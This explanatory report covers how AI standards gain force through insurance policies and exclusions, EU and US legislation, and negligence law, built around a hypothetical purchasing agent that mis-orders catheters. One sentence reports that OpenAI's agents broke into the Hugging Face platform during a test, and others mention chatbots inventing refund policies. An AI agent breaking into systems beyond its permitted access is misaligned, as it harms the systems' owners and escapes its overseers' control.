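American rules vary by state, but an insurer can generally rescind a policy, or undo it from the start, if the applicant made a false statement that mattered to the decision to insure. In 2022, Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind a cyber policy after a ransomware attack on its customer, International Control Services. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. Travelers alleged that the check protected only the firewall and not the servers. The company agreed to the rescission that summer and so lost its cover for the attack.

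Remedies under English law are more graduated. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can avoid the whole policy and keep the premium if a business misrepresented its position deliberately or recklessly. If the vendor was only careless about its certificate, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. An insurer that would have refused cover pays nothing but must return the premium. An insurer that charged 28,000 dollars but would have charged 112,000 may reduce the claim in the same proportion, so it pays a quarter of the 4 million dollars and the vendor must pay the remaining 3 million.

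A certificate can also lapse during the policy. If the policy makes certification a warranty, English law normally suspends cover during the lapse and restores it once the vendor renews the certificate. The insurer normally cannot rely on the lapse if the vendor shows that the lapse could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually happened. The vendor would probably keep its cover if the certificate lapsed because an auditor was late, but might lose it if the certificate lapsed because the system failed a test on order limits. Some American states have similar protections, while others enforce the policy's wording more strictly.

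### The exclusions of January 2026

Until recently, the vendor could have hoped that its ordinary insurance policies would cover AI losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers absorbed such losses under traditional policies because the wording did not exclude them, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers, published in 2025, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed they already had cover for generative AI.

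In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. ISO belongs to the data company Verisk and drafts the standard forms that most American insurers build on for general liability, the basic policy that covers a business when it injures other people or damages their property. It is unrelated to the International Organization for Standardization, also known as ISO.

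Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each form. CG 40 47, the broadest, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08, which is for policies that cover a firm's products and finished work, excludes bodily injury and property damage. All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a trained system able to create content or responses, including text and code. A purchasing agent built on a language model would almost certainly meet that definition.

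CG 40 47 would remove the vendor's general liability cover for the injured patients' claims. It would make little difference to the claim over the surplus catheters, because general liability policies do not normally cover purely financial losses. That claim would fall under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional or technical services. The insurer W.R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, quotes the exclusion as applying to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS warns that a claimant's mere allegation of AI involvement could trigger it.

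Lyons expects disputes over how far the new exclusions reach. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate but could still have a later claim excluded. The hospital case would raise a similar problem if a nurse had reviewed and approved the agent's order. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopt broad exclusions.

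State filing records don't show how many policies exclude generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count by the marketplace Trades Coverage, which found 4,078 state filing records for these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The headline presents those records as policies, but a record shows only that an insurer may use a form in one state, whether thousands of policies carry that form or none do.

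The approval figures also differ, though on either count regulators rarely refused. CSIS cites a 23 April 2026 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the filing tracker Insuraviews found an approval rate of just over 41% and a disapproval rate below 1% for filings between 1 January and 21 April. Insuraviews counted a wider group of insurers, and most of the remaining filings were presumably still pending.

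Approval of an exclusion does not oblige an insurer to use it. AIG got permission to use one but said it had no current plans to do so. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Before the forms took effect, a co-founder of the specialist insurance firm Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but his firm sells cover to replace what the forms exclude.

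Lam defends exclusions, arguing that an underwriter who cannot exclude one unfamiliar risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. This is a fair point, since the vendor still needs cover for fires and falls. The Insuraviews presenters predict that insurers will eventually use two kinds of exclusion: blanket exclusions, and exclusions with exceptions for AI use that is disclosed and auditable. A certificate would then be an obvious way to qualify for an exception.

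ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it is also drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. A post-mortem with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

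### What specialist policies offer

A small market sells explicit AI cover. Descriptions by CSIS, Big "I" and the Geneva Association (2026) show that insurers in this market would give the vendor and the hospital group quite different answers.

| Provider | Covers | Accepts or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Losses when a model performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | A technical examination, with the price based on the model's error rate |
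| Armilla | Legal costs and damages from poor performance, hallucinations and regulatory violations | An assessment of the model's quality |
| Testudo | Claims by others over AI outputs, including financial loss, injury and copyright infringement | Companies that use a vendor's AI; at launch, no developers or vendors |
| AXA XL (addition to a cyber policy) | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, violations of the EU's AI Act | Companies with their own generative models |
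| PICC, in China | Claims that generated content infringed copyright, portrait rights or reputation | A formal claim filed during the policy period |

The hospital group could have applied to Testudo, but the vendor could not, because it adapts a rented model and sells the result. AXA XL's cover would probably not help the vendor either, since the model isn't the vendor's own. That leaves Munich Re, Armilla and AIUC as plausible sources of cover.

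Insurers impose requirements in exchange for AI cover, but they have not settled on a common standard. Munich Re and Armilla assess systems themselves, so a vendor that satisfies them would not necessarily get a certificate that its customer's bank would accept. AIUC, by contrast, has its own published standard, AIUC-1. The insurer Beazley asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. One contributor to the Geneva Association's report, from the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, considers the available measures, including ISO/IEC 42001, too immature for reliable assessment.

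CSIS puts the limits of specialist cover at 25 million dollars per customer for Armilla and 50 million for AIUC. Either limit is well above the vendor's 4 million dollar loss, but the AI company that trained the model may struggle to get enough cover. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to 300 million dollars for emerging AI risks in October 2025, while its competitor Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. For small firms, price is more likely to be the obstacle. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms in the Geneva Association's survey would pay even 10% more in premiums for generative AI cover, compared with over 70% of medium-sized and large firms.

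### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five cover whether losses occur at random, how large the worst loss could be, how large the average loss is, how often losses happen, and whether the customer knows much more than the insurer. Two cover whether premiums can be adequate and coverage limits acceptable, and the last two cover whether the insurance is legal and consistent with public policy.

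Jia and colleagues applied these criteria to generative AI and found that the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap stand out as problems. CSIS relies on this assessment but reports it inconsistently. In one passage it lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the three failed criteria, and it counts five merely strained criteria in some places and six in another. Jia and colleagues expect losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term, so loss frequency does not belong among the failures. They describe some difficulty under each of the other six criteria, but call the whole evaluation subjective and open to debate.

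A certificate could help most with the information gap. The insurer doesn't know which safeguards the vendor has switched off to make the agent faster. This creates adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. There is a hint of this in the survey, where firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a serious failure were more interested in insurance. The gap also creates moral hazard, in which a customer takes less care once someone else will pay for the losses. Trout and colleagues note that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

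The average loss is uncertain partly because different risks are lumped together. CSIS illustrates the uncertainty with losses ranging from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for the Anthropic settlement, and attributes both to systems that confidently generate false content. But the Anthropic case concerned pirated books, not false output. An insurer that covered only AI purchasing agents would face a much narrower range of losses, and could narrow it further by requiring a cap on order size.

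Insurers usually start with low limits and raise them as claims data accumulate, but Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI agents, which change so fast that the data will describe systems customers no longer use. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. They propose using test scores in place of the missing claims history. An insurer could run the purchasing agent through thousands of trial orders, but it would still have to find out whether agents that do well in the trials cause fewer losses in hospitals.

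A certificate helps least with losses that strike many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 certified vendors, each with a 0.5% annual chance of a 4 million dollar loss. It collects 28 million dollars a year in premiums and expects to pay out 20 million. If the losses are independent, more than twelve will occur in a year only about once in 500 years, and twelve would cost the insurer 48 million. Now suppose that all the vendors rent the same model and that only a defect in that model can cause a loss. Each vendor's chance of a loss is still 0.5%, and the average payout is still 20 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and 4 billion dollars, or about 143 years of premiums, in a bad one.

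Real portfolios lie somewhere between these extremes. They may be close to the bad one, because three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The vendors could all hold genuine certificates and still fail on the same day. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses from failures at the model provider. Vendors would then be uninsured for the failure they can do least to prevent, and they would probably recover little from the provider because of the usual liability cap. CSIS proposes that the federal government bear the most extreme losses, as it does for terrorism.

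### Have insurers made anyone safer?

Advocates of AI insurance expect it to reduce harm as well as pay for it. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled American malpractice claims to learn how anaesthesia went wrong. They write that the resulting best practices helped sharply reduce deaths while insurance became easier to get.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison because it also covers fast-changing software, and its record is much less encouraging. In a 2025 study summarised by CSIS, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce good security. Requirements were shallow, and insurers applied them inconsistently. By routinely reimbursing ransom payments, insurers arguably helped to finance the attacks they were insuring against.

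The Travelers case fits this account, since the insurer discovered the missing login checks only after the attack. CSIS credits underwriters with determining what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, but accepts that they never acquired the tools to see inside their customers' systems. Perhaps insurers changed what companies wrote on application forms, and even what software they bought, without reducing losses much.

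Competition would explain much of this. An insurer that insists on a $60,000 certificate will lose customers to one that asks for a signed form, and may not be proved right for years. The same pressure is already visible in AI insurance. Before its launch, Testudo promised customers no invasive, time-consuming audits, which appeals to buyers but gives the insurer less chance to find a dangerous agent.

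Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form. Those reports would also let insurers check whether certified agents cause fewer losses, and any discount for certification depends on that.

### Regulators nobody elected

If insurers end up deciding which AI systems businesses can use, they will do so without a public mandate, an objection CSIS takes seriously. Insurers are not democratically accountable, and nobody requires them to weigh public interests beyond their own losses. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent a harm its customer will never have to pay for. If injured patients cannot win a claim against the vendor, for example, the vendor's insurer gains nothing by demanding the tests that would have protected them.

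CSIS replies that the alternative is often no rule at all, or one that is already out of date when it takes effect. Congress debated cybersecurity for decades and passed laws for a few sectors, while underwriters could change their requirements at each renewal. This is a good argument for letting insurers act while legislators deliberate, but a weaker defence of the results, because the cyber requirements seem to have achieved little. It also does not explain who will correct an insurer that asks for the wrong thing.

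State insurance commissioners, about a dozen of whom are elected, provide a partial check on insurers in the United States. They have rejected some AI exclusions as too broad, poorly defined or in conflict with state AI laws. But they generally cannot make an insurer sell cover. CSIS's main complaint is that insurers are withdrawing from AI without saying what customers must do to get cover.

The government has a more direct role in China. In March 2026, four state agencies issued guidelines that make AI a priority for specialised insurance, and the state controls PICC, which offers one of the early AI policies. But the declared aim is to speed up the adoption of new technology, so a Chinese insurer may be pressured to cover an agent that a cautious private insurer would reject.

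## How do legislatures and regulators give a private standard legal force?

When a contract or an insurance policy attaches consequences to a standard, they apply only to the businesses that signed, while a legislature can bind everyone in its territory. A legislature can also make a regulator treat a product as lawful because it follows a private standard, which no contract can do.

Few AI laws cover software that orders catheters, so suppose the vendor also sells the hospital group a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. The EU's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk, and several American states have passed or proposed laws on automated hiring decisions.

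### Four techniques, from strongest to weakest

| Technique | Example | Key words | If a company ignores the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Nevada's card-data law | "shall comply with the current version" of PCI DSS | It breaks the law |
| Presumption of conformity | EU AI Act, Article 40 | "shall be presumed to be in conformity" | It must show compliance some other way |
| Affirmative defence | Texas AI law | "substantially complies with the most recent version" of a NIST document | It loses one possible defence |
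| Duty to disclose | California frontier AI law | "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | It must still publish its approach to them |

Nevada law requires shops that accept payment cards to follow the card industry's data security standard, so a shop that ignores it breaks the law even if no data leaks. In many American states, an injured person can also establish carelessness by showing that the defendant violated a safety statute, a doctrine called negligence per se.

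Under a presumption, the vendor can still test its hiring program in its own way, but it then has to persuade the regulator that its method is good enough. Following the standard is usually cheaper for a small firm, so a presumption can work almost like a mandate.

The Texas defence applies when the state's Attorney General sues a company under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The company must have discovered the violation itself, and compliance with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised framework is relevant only if the company discovered it through an internal review. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the defence more broadly, as one for companies that comply with such a framework. The act also mainly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate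 unlawfully. An accidental order for ten thousand catheters would not violate it, and the defence would not help the vendor against the hospital group's own claim.

California's disclosure duty can make a private standard binding, although disclosure looks like the weakest way to give a standard legal force. The largest AI developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate outside standards, and they must then comply with it. The Attorney General can seek up to a million dollars per violation. A developer whose framework says it tests its models to a certain standard must therefore do so. It can change the framework later, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

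### Which edition becomes law?

Like contract drafters, legislatures have to choose between a fixed edition of a standard and whatever edition is current, but for legislatures the choice also raises a constitutional problem. If a law refers to the current edition, a private body can change people's legal duties without any vote. American federal agencies therefore have to name a fixed edition when they incorporate a standard into a regulation, and future "amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The EU also cites dated editions, so a revised standard needs a new citation.

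Fixed editions age badly if nobody updates them. Some American workplace safety rules still refer to standards from the 1960s.

The Texas and Nevada laws refer to the current edition. This is easier to justify in Texas, because nobody has to use a defence, whereas a Nevada shop must comply with whatever the card industry's council adopts next. But the Texas defence could still change without any decision by the Texas legislature. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. If NIST made such edits to the document Texas names, the defence would change too.

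A public official could instead approve each standard. Fryc describes a New York bill, S 1169, that would let the state's Attorney General designate standards in addition to NIST's. Most of the American bills refer to "recognized" frameworks but don't say who decides which ones qualify. A vendor certified to AIUC-1 might not find out whether that standard counts until a court rules.

### From a Commission request to a presumption in the EU

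Since 1985, EU legislation has set "essential requirements" in general terms, and European standards organisations have supplied the technical detail. The European Commission described how this works for AI in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The process begins with a request from the Commission, which in May 2023 asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI. The request now covers matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the organisations missed the first two deadlines, in April and August 2025.

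Experts appointed by national standards bodies draft the standards in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). Seven Commission officials are observers who explain the Act and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. Outsiders can comment on each draft during a public enquiry.

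The Commission then assesses the finished standard against a checklist, checking, for instance, whether its tests are reproducible and whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This citation gives the standard its legal effect. Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards organisations could in theory adopt a blank document, but it would have no special legal status without citation.

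Once the Commission has cited a standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to the standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

By late October 2026, this process had produced one cited standard. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a way to show conformity, especially with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. The vendor can therefore rely on a standard for its procedures, but not yet for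 the accuracy of its rankings, because the other standards are still in development.

Even this first presumption is uncertain in scope. The original sentence in Article 40 covers the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk AI, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for both sections without rewriting that sentence. A court would probably accept that the presumption covers both, since otherwise the citation would have very little effect.

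An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a vendor the European presumption. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable for satisfying Article 17 because it treats risk differently and its management system has a different overall objective. A vendor that paid for ISO/IEC 42001 certification to please the hospital group would still have to do further work to get the presumption.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

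The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems and gives as one reason that the standards were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules would have begun to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for general-purpose AI models |
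| 2 August 2026 | Most of the other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the new requirements apply to it can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The vendor therefore has a reason to release its hiring program before December 2027 and change it as little as possible afterwards. It would also need to work out whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

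Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Article 43 allows this only when harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the Act's Section 2 requirements. Manufacturers of these products will have to pay for an outside assessment unless JTC 21 finishes the missing standards or the Commission writes substitutes by August 2028.

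### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI company that supplies the vendor's language model is subject to separate rules for general-purpose AI. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for such models. It relies instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

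A company that signs the code may rely on it to show that it meets its obligations, while one that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The Digital Omnibus makes clear that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

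The Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, although only standards carry the presumption of conformity. The difference may be small in practice for a company that follows the code carefully, because the Commission also enforces these rules and would find it awkward to reject conduct it had already assessed as adequate.

It can be hard to tell what following the code involves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses legal interpretation and practice in other safety-critical industries to produce a checklist for a single commitment in the safety chapter. That commitment requires a company to divide four responsibilities among its staff: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must also provide enough people, money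 and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An auditor could easily check whether a company has named a risk owner, but would struggle to measure its culture.

### What American states have enacted

American states attach very different consequences to the same few standards.

| State | Role of outside standards | Who is covered | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Can support a defence | Developers and deployers | In force since January 2026 |
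| California | Developer must publish how it uses them | Largest AI developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Developer must publish how it handles them | Largest AI developers | From January 2027 |
| Montana | Deployer must consider them in its risk policy | Users of AI that controls critical infrastructure | Enacted in 2025 |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Required for risk management, and also a defence | Deployers, with the defence open to others | Repealed before it took effect |
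| Colorado, 2026 law | Apparently none | Companies that use automated tools in important decisions | From January 2027 |

Montana's law is a weak mandate. A deployer must have a risk management policy that "considers guidance and standards" in NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar document. A company that read the NIST framework and rejected half of it for good reasons could probably still comply.

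Colorado's 2024 law went much further. It required deployers of high-risk AI to run a "risk management policy and program" aligned with a recognised framework, and gave companies that followed such a framework a defence against the Attorney General. Fryc reports that a state working group later removed the references to outside standards from its proposed revision. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces its changes to the recommendations of a bipartisan legislative committee.

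The new law mainly requires openness towards the people affected. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes transparency and documentation duties and consumer rights that apply when an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists notice, record-keeping and human review. None of these duties depends on an outside standard, so Colorado seems to have abandoned both its mandate and its defence. If the law covers the hospital group, a nurse rejected with the program's help could correct wrong personal data and in some cases ask a person to reconsider the decision. A certificate would not excuse the group from its duty to allow either.

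Standards could conceivably return through regulations. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes that the Attorney General must issue regulations before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and individuals cannot sue. A pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law's start.

Illinois has taken a different approach. Large AI developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's new safety act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). No other state had required this. According to Wilson Sonsini, the act otherwise largely follows the California and New York models, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, with the audit requirement following later. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must also be experienced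 and have access to all necessary materials.

The federal government has no equivalent. Members of Congress put forward several bills on advanced AI in late 2026, but none had become law by early December.

### South Korea's preference for certified AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses a technique that the American and European examples lack. Under Article 30, a company that provides "high-impact" AI, a category that includes many medical uses, must try to have it verified and certified beforehand. The same article directs public bodies to give priority to certified products when they want to use high-impact AI.

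The duty on companies is weak, because a company could meet it by trying to get certified, even if it failed. The preference in public purchasing may have more force. If the vendor wanted to sell diagnostic software to a Korean public hospital and a rival's product was certified, the vendor could lawfully offer an uncertified product but would start at a disadvantage. In effect, the law makes public bodies prefer certified suppliers, as the hospital group does in the contract example. But the law gives the certificate no presumption of conformity, so a certified vendor would still have to meet the act's separate duties on risk management and human oversight.

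### Licensing the people who check

A legislature can license private organisations to check AI systems instead of choosing a standard and keeping it up to date. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark developed this idea under the name "regulatory markets". The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious errors, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. AI companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The government monitors the regulators' results and withdraws the licences of those that fall short.

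Recent American bills generally use a voluntary version, in which a company gains some benefit if its product passes tests by an independent verification organisation (IVO). One possible benefit, found in one of the proposals Trout and colleagues discuss, is a legal presumption that the developer took reasonable care. In a press release from Fathom, which campaigns for the IVO model, Hadfield summarises it as government setting safety outcomes and licensed experts verifying them.

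California has gone furthest. In September 2026, its governor signed two bills, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 establishes how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill for a pilot programme under the state's Department of Consumer Protection, according to Fathom. A bill before the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have had a state technology agency license organisations to check AI against best practices for preventing injury and property damage, but Virginia enacted only a study of the idea. In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers.

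Supporters argue that this approach can keep up with the technology. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, contrasts it with "freezing a single test into law". A verifier could change its tests after each new AI model, while a legislature might take years to change a test written into law.

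A company that chooses and pays its own verifier may choose a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Licensing verifiers is supposed to prevent this, and California's registry at least sets rules on independence. But to know when to withdraw a licence, the government would need to learn which verifiers approve systems that later cause harm. Serious failures may be too rare to reveal this quickly, as insurers have also found.

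### Should private bodies write the law?

Voters can't remove a member of JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the Commission does not ensure the process is open and accountable. It wants the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes made public.

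The Commission replies that it controls the process throughout, since it writes the request, attends the drafting meetings, and decides whether to cite the finished standard. It adds that industry has the technical knowledge and will be the standards' main user. According to a questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21.

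That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with undisclosed clients. The Commission admits that it holds no official statistics on whom the members represent, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. But consumer and small-business groups have had real influence. The EU pays the consumer organisation ANEC an average of 1.37 million euros a year for its work on standards of all kinds. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. A small-business association leads the working group on quality management.

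The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the Commission's written answers. In April, Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting about whether the Commission has legal means to demand more transparency from the standards organisations. On 27 November, the Ombudsman announced a formal call for improvement (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

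Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, so the Commission could also argue that their drafters do not really make law. But a small vendor that cannot afford to prove compliance another way has little choice but to follow them. A better argument is that the Commission makes the final decision on whether to cite a standard. This holds only if officials sometimes refuse, as their rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 suggests they do.

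### Can people read the rules without paying?

Standards organisations earn money by selling their documents, so a company may have to buy a standard to find out how to obtain a legal benefit. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made this practice harder to defend.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard forms part of EU law once its reference has been published. A builder had sued the supplier of crushed stone that it blamed for cracked floors in a Dublin building, and an Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such stone. The judges also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how harmonised standards are made.

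In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests. The Court of Justice ruled that people's interest in access to the law outweighed those interests, so the Commission had to disclose the standards, but the Court did not abolish copyright in them.

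The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but only once they have been cited. The vendor should therefore be able to request EN 18286 now. It has no similar right to drafts of the accuracy standard or minutes of the drafting meetings, although these would help it prepare for 2027. The Commission argues that releasing them would harm the standards organisations commercially.

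Free access could leave those organisations without enough money to write new standards. An American case suggests this risk may be limited. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards that governments had incorporated into law, and found little evidence that years of free posting had hurt the publishers' sales. Governments could also pay for the drafting, as the EU already does in part.

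### Are these really technical questions?

A hiring program can be fair in several ways that conflict. It might select men and women at the same rate, or wrongly reject qualified men and women at the same low rate. If the share of applicants who are qualified differs between the groups, even a very accurate program usually can't do both. A standard that specifies which rate vendors measure therefore sets a definition of fairness, even if it reads like an engineering document.

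The definition of risk raises the same problem. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A biased program that never gets the hospital group sued might be a small risk under ISO's definition and a large one under the Act's. This helps explain why the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable.

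In its checklist, the Commission tells drafters to avoid interpreting legal requirements, to try to keep such choices out of standards. But the Act requires that the risks remaining after safeguards are "judged to be acceptable", without fixing a level. If the standard doesn't set one, each vendor will have to decide privately what is acceptable, with a commercial interest in the answer. Outsiders can at least see and criticise a choice made in a published standard.

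Legislatures and regulators could also make more of these choices themselves. Since 1978, American federal guidelines on hiring have generally treated a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is crude, and employers have argued about it ever since, but public agencies chose it openly and can change it. A technical standard for hiring software could specify how to measure selection rates and leave the threshold to officials.

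## What weight do courts give a standard when no statute settles it?

No AI statute covers most of the harm a purchasing agent could do. Suppose the agent orders the wrong type of catheter and the hospital uses it, seriously injuring a patient. The patient has no contract with the vendor, so the main route to compensation is a negligence claim, which alleges carelessness that caused harm. The vendor will want to show the court its certificate, and the court will have to decide how much weight to give it.

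### What the patient has to prove

An American negligence claim has three elements, as Verbruggen explains in *Good governance of private standardization and the role of tort law* (2019). The vendor must have owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused the injury. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides the rest.

To decide whether there was a breach, the jury compares the vendor's conduct with the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable person in the vendor's position. Good intentions alone do not meet that standard. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), neighbours repeatedly warned a man that his haystack was a fire risk. He believed it was safe, but the court held him liable after it caught fire and damaged nearby buildings.

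A technical standard can affect the patient's claim in four ways. It can show that the risk was foreseeable, for instance by warning that language models invent catalogue numbers. It can show that a precaution was available. It can help the jury decide whether the vendor's conduct as a whole fell short. Finally, it can affect punitive damages, which American courts sometimes add to compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct.

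### When is it careless to leave out a safeguard?

The American judge Learned Hand reduced the question of breach to a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P has to be the reduction in probability. Suppose the vendor could pay 40,000 dollars a year to have a person confirm every order for an unfamiliar item, and this would cut the yearly chance of a 5 million dollar loss from 2% to 0.5% (all figures are invented). The expected loss would fall from 100,000 dollars a year to 25,000. Because this saving of 75,000 dollars exceeds the cost of the check, a vendor that omits the check would look careless, even if its standard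 does not require it.

The formula doesn't require every possible safeguard. If a second check also cost 40,000 dollars but only lowered the chance of a loss from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would reduce expected losses by 20,000 dollars a year. The vendor could reasonably leave it out, though the patient's lawyers will be able to point to the omission after the accident. If a well-known standard recommended the second check, the vendor would have a harder time persuading a jury that leaving it out was reasonable, even though the check would cost more than it saved.

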